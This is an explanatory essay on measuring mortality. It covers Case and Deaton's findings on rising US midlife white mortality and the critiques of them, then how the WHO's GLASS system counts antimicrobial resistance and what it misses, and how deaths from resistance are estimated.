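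avoidable deaths = (actual rate − expected rate) × population

People saved in 1999 would still have been at risk of dying in 2000, so Case and Deaton add them to the next year's population, minus those who would have died anyway and the roughly one-tenth who would have turned 55. If 1,000 people had been saved in 1999 and the expected death rate was 400 per 100,000, 896 of them would join the population for 2000 (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.996).

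The size of the excess depends heavily on the baseline. In a simplified example, a death rate is 400 per 100,000 in 1998 and 415 in 2013. The excess in 2013 is 15 per 100,000 if the baseline is flat. If the baseline falls by 1.8% a year, it reaches about 305 by 2013, and the excess is about 110. The paper's totals for 2013 differ by a similar factor, with 7,000 excess deaths on the flat baseline and 54,000 on the falling one.

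The flat baseline measures only how much mortality rose, while the falling baseline also counts the deaths that would have been avoided if mortality had kept declining. The falling baseline is reasonable here because mortality in the six comparison countries and among Hispanic Americans kept declining at about that rate. It is still a guess, because much of the earlier decline came from better treatment and changes in behaviour, which were not guaranteed to bring equal gains for another fifteen years.

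### Why nobody had seen it

Case and Deaton found this result unexpectedly. In an interview published by Writing Partners, Case recalled that they had been working on a paper about suicide and self-reported happiness. When they looked at CDC's mortality data in the summer of 2014, their first reaction was "We must have hit a wrong key", according to the introduction to their later book, quoted in Health Populi's *The Book on Deaths of Despair* (2020).

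Two leading medical journals then turned the paper down. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected it within hours, according to Medical Xpress (2015). The *New England Journal of Medicine* objected that the paper did not explain why suicides and the other causes were rising. Bernstein (2016) reports in *Economics* that Case compared this to a fire department that refuses to come until the homeowner can say what started the fire. Her complaint seems fair, because a journal that won't publish a count without an explanation delays recognition of a slow harm until the hardest step is done. The rejections caused little delay here, though, since the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper about 15 months after that summer.

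The longer delay came earlier. The rise began after 1998, and given the usual lag in the annual files, data up to 2005 were probably available by about 2008. A competent analyst could then have drawn much the same graph, six years before Case and Deaton did. Neither vague codes nor missing certificates would have prevented this, so by the test set out at the start, the delay came from inattention.

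Case and Deaton note that the increase did not appear in CDC's regular reports on mortality and health, perhaps because it is visible only when deaths are split by both age and race. Splitting them by just one could hide the rise. Suppose that 75% of people aged 45 to 54 are white non-Hispanic, 12% Black and 13% Hispanic, and that these shares stay fixed. With the changes in the table, the death rate for the whole age group falls by about 9 per 100,000, which looks like slow progress. If an analyst splits deaths only by race, older people dominate the figures, and death rates among white people aged 65 to 74 were falling by 2% a year.

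The headline measures that CDC published made the rise in white midlife deaths harder to notice. Its reports highlighted a narrowing gap in life expectancy between Black and white Americans, which sounds like good news. At ages 45 to 54, the ratio of Black to white death rates fell from 2.09 in 1999 to 1.40 in 2013. If white mortality had continued its earlier decline, the ratio would have been 1.97 in 2013, so most of the narrowing happened because white mortality stopped falling.

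Life expectancy is a poor measure for detecting a rise in midlife deaths. Case and Deaton (2017) explain in *Mortality and morbidity in the 21st century* that saving a child raises life expectancy at birth much more than saving a fifty-year-old, and that gains among children and old people can offset losses in midlife. Life expectancy for white non-Hispanic Americans did not fall until 2014, about fifteen years after their midlife mortality began to rise.

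Several researchers had found parts of the pattern before Case and Deaton. CDC's 2004 comparison of 11 states pointed to the middle-aged, and studies from 2010 described rising suicide in that age group and rising deaths from opioids. In 2012 Olshansky and colleagues reported falling life expectancy among white people who had not finished high school. A post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, *Rising Mortality Among Non-Hispanic Whites Is Only Among Women* (2016), criticized Case and Deaton for not citing work by Kindig and a co-author, who found that female mortality was rising, especially in the South. Case and Deaton claimed only that nobody, to their knowledge, had noticed that these increases were large enough to raise the total.

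That claim was probably right, and it is the main lesson of the case. Anyone with an internet connection could have produced the central figure from CDC WONDER, but different people studied suicides and overdoses, each group looking only at its own subject. Apparently nobody had the job of checking whether deaths from all causes were still falling in each large group of the population.

### The ages inside the age group

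Within days of publication, the statistician Andrew Gelman of Columbia University pointed out on his blog that Case and Deaton had not adjusted for age within the ten-year band. As the large generation born after the Second World War moved through the band, the average age of white non-Hispanic people in it rose from 49.1 in 1989 to 49.7 in 2013. At these ages, the risk of death rises by about 8% with each year, so an increase of roughly half a year in average age can raise the group's death rate by 4% or 5% even if the risk at each age stays the same.

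This is age-composition bias, a change in a group's rate caused only by a shift in the ages within the group. Suppose the group contained just two ages, with death rates of 300 per 100,000 at the younger age and 500 at the older. If 45% of the people are at the older age, the group's rate is 390 (0.55 × 300 + 0.45 × 500). If that share grows to 55%, the group's rate rises to 410, even though the death rate at each age has not changed.

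In *Age-aggregation bias in mortality trends*, Gelman and Auerbach (2015) first held the death rate at each single year of age at its 2013 level and let only the population change. The ageing of the population alone reproduced about half of the rise since 1999 and all of the rise since 2005. They then adjusted the observed death rates for age. The adjusted rate rose from 1999 to 2005 and was flat afterwards, whether they weighted the ages by the 1999 population, by the 2013 population or equally.

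After the adjustment, the patterns also differed between men and women, which Case and Deaton had described as similar. The death rate among women rose over the whole period, most clearly in the South. Among men, it rose until 2005 but had fallen almost back to its starting level by 2013.

Deaton answered with death rates for single years of age, which largely remove the problem. Gelman published them on his blog. Rounded to whole numbers, they were:

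| Age | Deaths per 100,000, 1999 | Deaths per 100,000, 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 262 | 261 | −0.6% |
| 46 | 293 | 290 | −1.1% |
| 47 | 306 | 324 | +5.8% |
| 48 | 337 | 343 | +1.7% |
| 49 | 359 | 385 | +7.1% |
| 50 | 377 | 422 | +12.1% |
| 51 | 429 | 466 | +8.6% |
| 52 | 445 | 481 | +8.2% |
| 53 | 545 | 527 | −3.4% |
| 54 | 555 | 573 | +3.1% |

Rates rose at seven of the ten ages, and Deaton said he and Case stood by their results. But the same numbers support much of the criticism. The average of the ten rates rose by 16 per 100,000, or 4%, about half the increase of 33.9 that the paper had reported. Comparing only the first and last years also doesn't show that the increase had ended by 2005.

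Some of Gelman's readers suspected a different error. The United States began using ICD-10 for deaths in 1999, exactly when the trend turned, and they wondered whether the new codes had caused the turn. Other readers pointed out that new codes don't change the total number of deaths, and the paper's main series covered deaths from all causes. New codes can still move deaths from one cause to another, which is a reason for care with any suicide or poisoning series that crosses 1999.

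The bias from ageing has little effect on the international comparison. Gelman and Auerbach put it at about 5%, while death rates in the other countries and among other American groups had fallen by around 20%. But if ageing explains up to half of the rise, correcting for it could remove as much as half of the smaller death toll of 96,000, but only about a tenth of the larger one of 488,500.

Minton, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Two cheers for a small giant*, argue that the flaw was simple enough for peer reviewers to have caught. They counted seven posts by Gelman between 6 and 18 November 2015, in which he worked out the correction with help from other bloggers and, at first, from Case and Deaton. The rise had gone unnoticed for years, but once people were looking at the data, the correction took about two weeks. News coverage came even faster, and 84 outlets had reported on the original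 paper by the end of December.

Minton and colleagues also objected to the narrow age band. They plotted death rates for each year of age and found the largest relative increases among white people in their twenties and thirties. The Commonwealth Fund's *Mortality Trends Among Working-Age Whites* (2016) found that death rates were higher in 2014 than in 1999 at ages 22 through 56. Because few people die young, the increases among younger adults added fewer deaths than those in midlife, but they suggest that the problem was never specific to middle age.

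### The 2017 extension

In their 2017 paper, Case and Deaton accepted that ageing had caused part of the increase they first reported. Their age-adjusted figures for ages 45 to 54 showed a rise of 36 deaths per 100,000 among women and 9 among men between 1998 and 2015, which confirmed the difference between the sexes. The rise among men was slight, even though the comparison starts in 1998, the year with the lowest rate, and so shows the largest possible rise.

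For most of the paper they switched to five-year age groups, which removes nearly all the bias. The average age of white non-Hispanic people in the 50 to 54 group increased by only 0.09 years between 1990 and 2015. They also extended the comparison to 13 countries, where death rates at ages 50 to 54 fell by 1.9% a year on average, while the rate for white non-Hispanic Americans rose by 0.5% a year. The next table gives some results by cause.

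| Average yearly change at ages 50–54, 1999–2015 | All causes | Drugs, alcohol and suicide | Heart disease | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US white non-Hispanic | +0.5% | +5.4% | −1.0% | −1.1% |
| US Black non-Hispanic | −2.3% | +0.1% | −2.7% | −2.4% |
| US Hispanic | −1.5% | +1.0% | −2.5% | −1.5% |
| United Kingdom | −2.1% | +1.0% | −4.0% | −2.3% |
| Canada | −1.1% | +2.5% | −3.0% | −1.8% |
| Germany | −1.9% | −2.3% | −3.5% | −2.1% |

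Case and Deaton now said their main concern was that mortality had kept improving in other rich countries but not in the United States. Whether white mortality had risen or only levelled off mattered less to them. This claim is easier to defend than the 2015 headline, and Gelman had endorsed it from the start.

### Despair or drug supply

Case and Deaton call deaths from suicide, drug and alcohol poisoning and alcohol-related liver disease "deaths of despair". They attribute these deaths to a long decline in the lives of Americans without a bachelor's degree, which began with worsening job prospects for people entering the labour market and spread to marriage, family life and health. They argue that opioid prescribing made an existing problem much worse.

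Ruhm, who had estimated the missing drug names on overdose certificates, disagreed in the working paper *Deaths of Despair or Drug Problems?* He argued that the crisis was primarily a drug crisis, caused by changes in the availability and cost of drugs, and used county data to dispute that worsening economic conditions explained it. Case and Deaton (2018), in *Deaths of despair redux*, replied that he had refuted a theory they did not hold. They had already shown that these deaths kept rising through the Great Recession, which began in December 2007, and did not track incomes. They had also shown that incomes had done no better among Black and Hispanic Americans, whose death rates were falling.

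They also defended their emphasis on the other two causes, suicide and alcoholic liver disease. Among white non-Hispanic people aged 25 to 64, the age-adjusted suicide rate rose in every state between 1999 and 2015, and deaths from alcoholic liver disease and cirrhosis rose in every state except Maryland and New Jersey. A cheaper supply of opioids would not obviously cause more cirrhosis.

Part of the disagreement is about classification. Ruhm counted suicides by drugs as drug deaths and left out cirrhosis of unspecified cause, which Case and Deaton describe as the largest category of liver deaths and closely linked to drinking. Both choices increase the share of deaths attributed to drugs. When someone dies from taking pills, the certifier may have no way to know whether the person meant to die, so the line between overdose and suicide is uncertain whichever rule an analyst uses.

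The figures in the 2015 paper partly support both explanations, drug supply and despair. Among white people aged 45 to 54, drug and alcohol poisoning made up 60% of the combined increase in deaths from poisoning, suicide and liver disease. No other cause grew nearly as fast, which suggests that supply mattered a great deal. But suicide and liver disease made up the other 40%. Among people with no more than a high school education, all three causes together account for only 73.5 of the 134.4 additional deaths per 100,000. Drugs alone therefore leave much of this group's increase unexplained, and so does despair, unless it also raises deaths from heart and lung disease.

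Later events strengthened the case that drug supply explained the deaths. Case and Deaton report that drug deaths more than doubled between 2013 and 2019 among Black and Hispanic Americans without a bachelor's degree, as illicit fentanyl was spreading. Despair would have had to rise in those groups in the same few years that a new drug arrived, which seems unlikely. Yet their suicide rates also rose by a third over the period, which fentanyl does not easily explain.

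The phrase "deaths of despair" makes the argument needlessly harder to settle. Case and Deaton say it was only a label, not an explanation, and they define it by cause of death. But they also say they think of all these deaths as suicides in a very broad sense, which is a kind of explanation. Death certificates don't record despair, and a count of overdoses would look the same whether people took more drugs because their lives were worse or because the drugs had become cheaper and more dangerous. Probably both happened, with supply driving most of the growth in overdoses, but mortality statistics alone can't be used to determine how much each contributed.

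### The stalled decline in heart disease

In their commentary on the 2015 paper, Ellen Meara and Jonathan Skinner pointed out that deaths of despair would not have been numerous enough to reverse the trend if white Americans had kept up their progress against other diseases. Case and Deaton accepted this. Among white non-Hispanic people in their late forties and early fifties, the yearly decline in deaths from heart disease and cancer slowed from 2% in the 1990s to 1% after 2000. The decline in heart disease deaths stopped between 2009 and 2015. In Canada, deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide also rose, by 2.5% a year, but heart disease deaths fell quickly enough for total mortality to keep declining.

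The share of the problem due to despair therefore depends on the baseline. Against a flat baseline, the three causes explain slightly more than the whole increase from 1999 to 2013. Against the falling baseline, the white non-Hispanic death rate should have been about 296 per 100,000 in 2013, but it was 415. Deaths from the three causes rose by 37 per 100,000, less than a third of that gap of about 120. Most of the lost progress was in ordinary diseases, and the phrase "deaths of despair" draws attention away from them.

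Trends in heart disease do not closely follow trends in obesity, though obesity is an obvious possible cause. Obesity was rising faster among Black Americans than among white Americans, yet Black Americans made rapid progress against heart disease. Heart deaths also kept falling in Britain, where 25% of adults were obese, compared with 28% of white non-Hispanic Americans.

The all-cause total shows that something went wrong, but explaining it depends on the causes recorded on death certificates, which may be misleading. The 2015 paper had set diabetes aside because deaths from it were not increasing. But according to research by Stokes and Preston that Case and Deaton cite, the choice of underlying cause is partly arbitrary when a certificate mentions both diabetes and heart disease, and US statistics may understate deaths due to diabetes by a factor of four. Some of the stalled progress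 against heart disease could therefore reflect diabetes deaths recorded as heart disease.

### Who holds a degree, and who is missing

Comparisons by education can also mislead because the makeup of each group changes. Suppose 70 of every 100 people lack a degree. Sixty of them have a death rate of 500 per 100,000 and the other ten have a rate of 300, so the group's average is 471. If colleges expand and the healthier ten get degrees, the rate for people without one rises to 500, although nobody's health has changed.

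This weakens some of the earlier research more than it weakens Case and Deaton's. Olshansky and colleagues found falling life expectancy among people without a high school diploma, but that group had shrunk sharply and probably contained a growing share of people who were already sick when they left school. Bound and colleagues instead ranked people by education and compared fixed shares of the population. In the least educated quarter, they found no change in survival for women between 1990 and 2010 and an improvement for men. Case and Deaton avoided the problem of the shrinking group by combining everyone with no more than a high school education, whose share of white people aged 45 to 54 had barely changed since the early 1990s.

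That defence has since weakened. Case and Deaton report that the share of white Americans with a bachelor's degree rose from 30% of those born in 1965 to 40% of those born in 1970. People born in 1970 turned 45 in 2015, the last year of the 2017 data. Unless comparisons by degree in later years allow for this change, some of the growing gap will reflect changes in who earned a degree.

The claim that the reversal was confined to white non-Hispanic Americans holds only among the three groups that Case and Deaton compared. The 2015 paper's table has rows for white, Black and Hispanic people but none for Native Americans, so a rise among Native Americans could not have appeared in the results. Small populations are hard to measure from death certificates, because a few errors in recording race can distort the rate. If 30 of every 100 Native American deaths were wrongly recorded as white, the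 Native American death rate would look 30% too low, while the white rate would hardly change. But the omission repeats the mistake that the paper had exposed in CDC's tables, which hadn't shown rising white mortality because nobody had split the data in the right way.

### Midlife mortality since 2015

The deaths that Case and Deaton had described continued to rise. The preface to their 2020 book, *Deaths of Despair*, puts deaths from suicide, overdose and alcoholic liver disease at 158,000 in 2018. In *Reply to Polizzi and Dowd* (January 2024), Abrams, Myrskylä and Mehta cited a series of studies that found unusually poor mortality trends among working-age people in the United States compared with similar countries. They added that deaths at retirement age also matter. Polizzi and Dowd had asked what US life expectancy would be if American death rates had changed as they did elsewhere, and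 found that working ages mattered most. Abrams and colleagues used a comparison within the United States, which gave more weight to older people.

Deaths rose sharply during the pandemic, and some kinds have since fallen, including overdose deaths, although late records may exaggerate that recent drop. *Temporal Trends and Demographic Disparities in Mortality Due to Coronary Artery Disease* tracks deaths from coronary disease and hypertension up to 2024. At ages 45 to 64, the age-adjusted rate rose by 2.0% a year from 2000 to 2018 and by 8.9% a year from 2018 to 2021, then fell by 3.7% a year from 2021 to 2024. These figures are not directly comparable with Case and Deaton's because they cover all racial groups and only some heart deaths.

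Three years of decline since 2021 have only brought the rate back to about where its earlier upward trend would have taken it. Compounding the yearly changes puts the 2024 rate about 15% above its 2018 level. It would have been about 13% above if it had kept rising by 2.0% a year.

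## What does the WHO's resistance surveillance system count, and what does it miss?

Death certificates rarely reveal antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive drugs that used to kill them or stop their growth. If a patient dies of pneumonia because antibiotics didn't work, the doctor will probably record only "pneumonia". Counting resistance therefore has to start with hospital laboratory tests on living patients. The WHO gathers laboratory results through its Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS) and estimates that about one in six confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant. The estimate is based on tested infections from about half of the world's countries, and it doesn't measure how many of the patients died.

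### From a blood sample to a global figure

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital with a high fever and falling blood pressure. His doctor suspects a bloodstream infection and orders a blood culture, so the laboratory keeps a sample of his blood warm in a bottle of nutrients for several days. Bacteria grow, and a technician identifies them as *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a gut bacterium that often causes severe infections in hospitals. The laboratory now has an isolate, meaning a microbe grown from a patient's sample, and can test it against drugs.

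In one common test, the technician spreads the isolate over a plate and lays paper discs containing antibiotics on top. A drug that works leaves a clear ring around its disc where nothing grows. The technician measures the diameter of each ring and compares it with a published cut-off for that drug. If the cut-off is 20 millimetres, a ring of 26 millimetres means the isolate is susceptible, and a ring of 12 millimetres means it is resistant.

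The hospital sends its results to a national centre, which combines them with results from other hospitals and removes repeats, so that a patient who gave four samples counts once. The centre then submits the national data to the WHO, with details such as patients' age and sex.

The man's infection reaches GLASS only if he gets to a hospital that has a working laboratory and takes part in national surveillance, his doctor orders a culture, and the bacteria grow. If he took antibiotics at home first, they may stop susceptible bacteria from growing in the culture, leaving no isolate to report. Resistant bacteria are more likely to survive the antibiotics and be counted.

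The WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* uses more than 23 million confirmed infections, collected since 2016. It covers eight kinds of bacteria, 22 antibiotics and four types of infection: bloodstream, urinary tract, gastrointestinal and gonorrhoea. It tracks 93 combinations of these, such as *K. pneumoniae* in the blood tested against the drug imipenem. Pneumonia is not included, so a lung infection appears only if the bacteria reach the blood. This is a serious gap. *The burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in the WHO African region* (Sartorius, Gray and colleagues, 2023) estimates that infections of the lungs and chest accounted for nearly half of that region's deaths from resistance.

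### How participation grew

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in 1945, so experts knew of the danger long before anyone could measure it worldwide. In 2014 the WHO published a global surveillance report with data from 114 countries on nine combinations of bacteria and drugs. It found high resistance in every region. But countries had no common rules for choosing patients, testing isolates or reporting results, so the data could not be reliably compared or used to calculate a global trend. Most of the necessary records did not exist, so closer analysis could not have solved the problem, as it could have for midlife mortality in the United States.

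The WHO launched GLASS in 2015 to set common standards for tracking drug resistance. Only 25 countries reported for 2016, the first year, probably because the new requirements were stricter than those for the 2014 report. For 2023, 104 countries and territories reported. The table groups the WHO's member states by region and gives the median resistance in each.

| WHO region | Member states reporting for 2023 | Share | Median resistance |
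|---|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | 10 of 11 | 90.9% | 31.1% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 16 of 21 | 76.2% | 30.0% |
| Europe | 31 of 53 | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Africa | 27 of 47 | 57.4% | 19.6% |
| Western Pacific | 10 of 27 | 37.0% | 9.1% |
| Americas | 7 of 35 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

The table adds up to 101 of 194 member states, and the total of 104 also includes three territories. The other 93 states, or 48%, sent no data for 2023, which matches the share given in the Pan American Health Organization's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025). The organization also coordinates a separate surveillance network for Latin America, so some countries in the Americas may measure resistance without reporting it to GLASS, and the 20% probably understates what their own officials know.

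The reporting countries hold more than 70% of the world's population, but that share is a poor measure of how many people's infections GLASS could detect, because a large country may report from only a few big hospitals. Only 48 of the 104 countries had all the core parts of a surveillance system that the WHO recommends, including quality checks on their laboratories.

The WHO also scored the reporting countries on the completeness of their data, and the overall score was 53.8%. The score measures how well each country documents its surveillance. According to Dawn's *AMR data*, it covers four areas: the national system, how well its hospitals represent the country, the data on each infection type, and the details about patients. A country could do well on the last two with excellent records from a few hospitals in its capital. The score does not measure the share of resistant infections reported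 to GLASS, which is unknown because nobody has counted the infections that went untested.

### What "one in six" means

The WHO reports that antibiotic-resistant bacteria caused about one in six confirmed infections in 2023. That figure is based on the median resistance rate across the 93 combinations, which was 17.2%. The median gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones, and it can differ greatly from the share of patients whose bacteria resist at least one drug.

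Gonorrhoea shows how large the difference can be. By the same method, only 1 in 125 gonorrhoea infections was resistant, because the method takes the median across six drugs and resistance to four of them was below 1%. But 75.0% of infections were resistant to ciprofloxacin, once a standard treatment, and 12.6% were resistant to azithromycin. The 1 in 125 figure would badly mislead a doctor who wants to prescribe ciprofloxacin.

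The individual combinations are more useful, and the next table shows them for bloodstream infections. Cefotaxime is a third-generation cephalosporin, a type of antibiotic that doctors often choose first for serious infections. Imipenem is a carbapenem, one of the stronger drugs that doctors try to reserve for infections that other antibiotics cannot cure.

| Bacterium and drug | Resistant in 2023 | Region with the highest share | Yearly change, 2018–2023 |
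|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, third-generation cephalosporins | 44.8% | Africa, 70.7% | Stable |
| *K. pneumoniae*, cefotaxime | 55.2% | Africa, 77.8% | Stable |
| *Staphylococcus aureus*, methicillin | 27.1% | Eastern Mediterranean, 50.3% | Stable |
| *Acinetobacter*, imipenem | 54.3% | Eastern Mediterranean, 66.5% | +5.3% |
| *K. pneumoniae*, imipenem | 16.7% | South-East Asia, 41.2% | +15.3% |
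| *E. coli*, imipenem | 2.4% | South-East Asia, 17.5% | +12.5% |
| *Salmonella* (non-typhoidal), ciprofloxacin | 18.0% | Europe, 36.2% | +9.4% |

Each yearly change is a percentage of the previous year's rate. If resistance to imipenem in *K. pneumoniae* rose by 15.3% every year, it roughly doubled, from about 8% of infections in 2018 to 16.7% in 2023. When imipenem fails, doctors have few other drugs to try, and many hospitals in poorer countries cannot get those drugs.

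PAHO announced that resistance was rising in "over 40% of the monitored antibiotics", which makes the finding sound broader than it is. The WHO tracked global trends for only 16 of the 93 combinations. For the other 77, it has an estimate for 2023 but no global trend. Its list of trends in important bacteria contains seven clear increases, or 44% of the 16, and all seven involve imipenem or ciprofloxacin.

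A stable trend can also hide a large harm if resistance was already high at the start. Resistance to third-generation cephalosporins did not clearly rise between 2018 and 2023, but almost half of the *E. coli* bloodstream infections that laboratories test are resistant to these drugs.

### Why testing only failed treatments inflates resistance

In many hospitals, doctors order a culture only for patients whose first antibiotic has failed, because tests cost money and take days. These patients are much more likely than others to have a resistant infection.

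Suppose a district has 1,000 infections in a year, and 100 of them (10%) are resistant. Doctors test 80% of the resistant infections, because most of those patients fail to recover on the first drug, but only 10% of the other 900.

- Resistant infections tested: 80% of 100 = 80
- Other infections tested: 10% of 900 = 90
- Measured resistance: 80 ÷ (80 + 90) = 47%

Every laboratory result in this example is correct, yet the district reports almost five times its true level of resistance. Testing more patients in the same way would not correct the error. If the district had 100,000 infections instead of 1,000, it would still report 47% resistance.

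Such selection can also distort trends. Suppose the district improves its service and now tests 30% of the other infections, while true resistance climbs from 10% to 15%. It will find 120 resistant infections among 375 tested, or 32%, which is a third lower than before even though true resistance has risen by half.

This makes the increases in GLASS more convincing. The number of bloodstream infections with test results, relative to population, rose by a median of 20.0% a year between 2016 and 2023. Wider testing should normally bring in more ordinary infections and so lower the measured share that are resistant. Gwen Knight, a professor at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine who has studied drug resistance, argues in *WHO's 2025 GLASS Report* that a rise despite wider testing suggests a real increase. She allows for an exception when a particular resistant strain attracts attention,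 since doctors may then look for it more often. Her argument is sound, so the trends in GLASS are probably more trustworthy than its estimates of how common resistance is.

Reported resistance levels seem most doubtful where testing is rare. Across 95 countries, the WHO found that those testing fewer bloodstream infections per million people tended to report higher median resistance (a strong negative correlation, r = −0.74). Selective testing would produce this pattern, but so would real differences in resistance, because countries with few laboratories also tend to have poor sanitation, weak infection control and little choice of drugs. The WHO accepts that both may contribute.

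The WHO also reviewed published studies, which often reported even higher resistance than GLASS did. The WHO treats this as support for its figures, but the studies probably relied heavily on large referral hospitals, which receive the sickest patients and those whom other hospitals failed to cure. GLASS and the studies may agree because they share this bias, which would make both sets of figures too high.

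### What the adjustment can repair

The WHO produces its global estimates with Bayesian models rather than by simply averaging the submitted percentages. The models combine each country's results with patterns found across all countries, so that a country with few isolates does not get an extreme estimate.

The models first adjust for age and sex, because the patients hospitals test may be older or more often male than the general population.

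The models then adjust for how much each country tests by estimating how resistance changes with surveillance coverage and predicting what a country would report if it tested more. Suppose countries with 100 tested infections per million people report 50% resistance on average, while countries with 1,000 report 20%. If a country with 100 tested infections per million measured 60% resistance, the models would estimate a lower level, because they attribute part of the high figure to narrow testing.

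It is hard to know how large the correction should be. If poor countries have both fewer tests and more resistance, the correction removes some real resistance along with the bias, and the submitted data cannot show how much. In the district above, the laboratory found 80 resistant infections among 170 tested. It would have found the same numbers if doctors had tested 17% of all patients at random and 470 of the 1,000 infections had been resistant. The same results therefore fit a true resistance level of either 10% or 47%, and only information about the untested patients could show which is correct. A survey could provide that information by testing everyone with certain symptoms for a few months, whether or not the first drug had failed.

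Adjustment also cannot replace data that countries never sent. The estimate for the Americas comes from seven of 35 member states. Adjustment cannot supply details that hospitals never recorded, either. Knight quotes Esther van Kleef, who worked on the analysis, as saying that GLASS needs better data on where infections began, since trends in hospitals may differ from those in the community.

The WHO says the adjusted estimates give a reliable picture at national, regional and global levels. This seems too confident for many countries, since the WHO also reports that more than half of those submitting data lack the basic infrastructure to make it reliable. The models probably improve comparisons between regions, but a national estimate based on a few referral hospitals is still partly a guess about people not treated there.

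### Where resistance does the most damage

The percentage of isolates that are resistant is a poor guide to harm because it leaves out how many people fall ill. If 1,000 people in a region have serious infections and 20% of the infections are resistant, 200 people have a resistant infection. If 200 people in another region of the same size have serious infections and 50% of the infections are resistant, only 100 people have a resistant infection, but that region would look much worse in GLASS.

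Africa resembles the first region. Sartorius and colleagues estimate that in 2019 the WHO African Region had the largest burden of death and illness from resistance of any WHO region, despite what they call a relatively low prevalence of resistance. Infections were so common that even a modest resistant share harmed many people. In the GLASS data, however, African resistance is above the global median, and more than 70% of *E. coli* and *K. pneumoniae* bloodstream infections are resistant to third-generation cephalosporins. The two sources cover different years and mixtures of bacteria, so they don't directly contradict each other, but selective testing may explain part of the gap.

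The region also has some of the fewest laboratories. The WHO cites a study of 14 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, which found that only 1.3% of clinical laboratories were designated to test for bacteria, and only 18% of those had automated equipment for testing resistance. Without these tests, a doctor has to guess which antibiotic to use, and if the patient dies, nobody learns whether the bacteria were resistant.

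Even where laboratories test isolates, they seldom record what happened to the patient. Sartorius and colleagues had some resistance data from all six countries of central sub-Saharan Africa, but no local data on how often infections killed people or how much resistance added to the risk. GLASS likewise counts a patient who recovers on a second antibiotic and a patient who dies as one resistant infection each. The WHO reports that carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* and *Acinetobacter* kill more than 30% of the people they infect, but that figure comes from its separate 2024 review of dangerous bacteria.

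So resistance is probably measured least where it does the most damage. Selective testing exaggerates the resistant share of infections, while leaving patients untested keeps the number of known resistant infections far too low. The African percentages may therefore be too high while the harm in Africa is still much larger than GLASS can show.

### The loss of funding

Much of the growth in GLASS depended on foreign aid. The British government launched the Fleming Fund in 2015 with an initial £265 million to help poorer countries in Africa and Asia collect and share resistance data, according to *UK government shutters aid program fight antimicrobial resistance* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. A second phase began in 2023 with up to £210 million more. The two sums add up to £475 million, the total given by Itad (2026), a consultancy that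 evaluated the programme.

The Fleming Fund's money went to laboratories, training and data systems, and some went directly to GLASS. According to the Fund's technical lead in *WHO launches the Global Antibiotic Resistance Surveillance (GLASS) Report 2025*, it supported surveillance in more than 30 countries, and those countries had reported more data than ever before. New diagnostic services also helped one hospital in South-East Asia detect two outbreaks of multi-drug-resistant bacteria in a children's intensive care unit early enough for staff to improve infection control.

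Itad found that the Fund had transformed how the countries it supported responded to drug resistance. Itad's analysis used the WHO's country indicators, which are fairly weak evidence if governments score themselves.

In 2025 the UK government decided to close the Fleming Fund. Parallel Parliament's *Fleming Fund* (2025) reproduces an answer in which a health minister, Baroness Merron, explained that Britain was cutting aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for security and defence. *Tackling antimicrobial resistance* (2026), from the UK's Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA), confirms that the Fund formally ended in March 2026. APHA had worked with laboratories abroad for seven years, and its staff concluded that improvements would not last without reliable supplies and continuing investment. Even well-trained technicians cannot produce isolates when their laboratory runs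 out of culture bottles.

American support has fallen as well. In *Funding Cuts Push Global Health Partnerships Toward Local Ownership*, Grossi (2026) reports a speaker's account of the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, the US withdrawal from the WHO and budget cuts in Europe. These decisions affected global health in general, so their effect on resistance surveillance is harder to trace than the effect of the Fleming Fund's closure.

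In a 2026 WHO survey of 183 countries, only 36% reported having a national reference laboratory equipped to test the selected bacteria and fungi, and just over half reported systems to monitor antibiotic use and resistance (KBC, *WHO warns of gaps in global flight against antimicrobial resistance*, 2026).

In November 2026, the WHO was still quoting a global estimate based on 2023 data. For Europe, the WHO and the European Union's disease agency had newer figures, estimating that infections with resistant *K. pneumoniae* rose by 72% between 2019 and 2025, according to allAfrica's *Patients Running Out of Options As Antibiotics Stop Working Against Common Infections* (2026). Resistant *Acinetobacter* bloodstream infections had almost halved since their 2021 peak. Even among the 51 countries in the analysis, 16 lacked a standardized national approach.

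When the American system for recording overdoses weakens, provisional counts fall, but a weaker GLASS could overstate or understate resistance. If a hospital can no longer afford routine cultures and goes back to testing only patients whose treatment has failed, its measured resistance will jump. If countries with high resistance stop reporting, an unadjusted global average will fall. Anyone comparing the next GLASS figures with those for 2023 will need to check which countries and hospitals dropped out, and whether the others changed which patients they test.

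## How were deaths from antimicrobial resistance estimated without records that name it?

Neither GLASS nor death certificates show how many people die because of resistance, so researchers have had to estimate the toll by combining several kinds of incomplete records in statistical models. The best-known estimates come from a 2022 *Lancet* paper, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (the 2022 burden study). It estimates 1.27 million attributable deaths in 2019, meaning deaths that would not have happened if the resistant infections had been treatable. It also estimates 4.95 million associated deaths, which would not have happened without the resistant infections. The records behind both figures are plentiful in a few rich countries but scarce in some of the regions with the most deaths.

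### What the certificate leaves out

In September 2010 a 17-day-old baby died in a Virginia hospital after catching methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA), a bacterium that survives many common antibiotics. He was the fourth baby in the unit to catch it, and eight more fell ill, according to a Reuters investigation published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal. His death certificate gave the cause as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It did not mention MRSA, according to *Many superbug deaths in US go uncounted* in Becker's Hospital Review.

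Death certificates have room to record drug resistance, but the doctors who complete them may leave it out. According to ISRCTN's *Understanding the impact of resistant bugs on deaths in England*, an entry in a registry of medical studies, doctors are more likely to record a chronic illness such as cancer as the main cause and often understate infection's role. They may also have no laboratory result to rely on.

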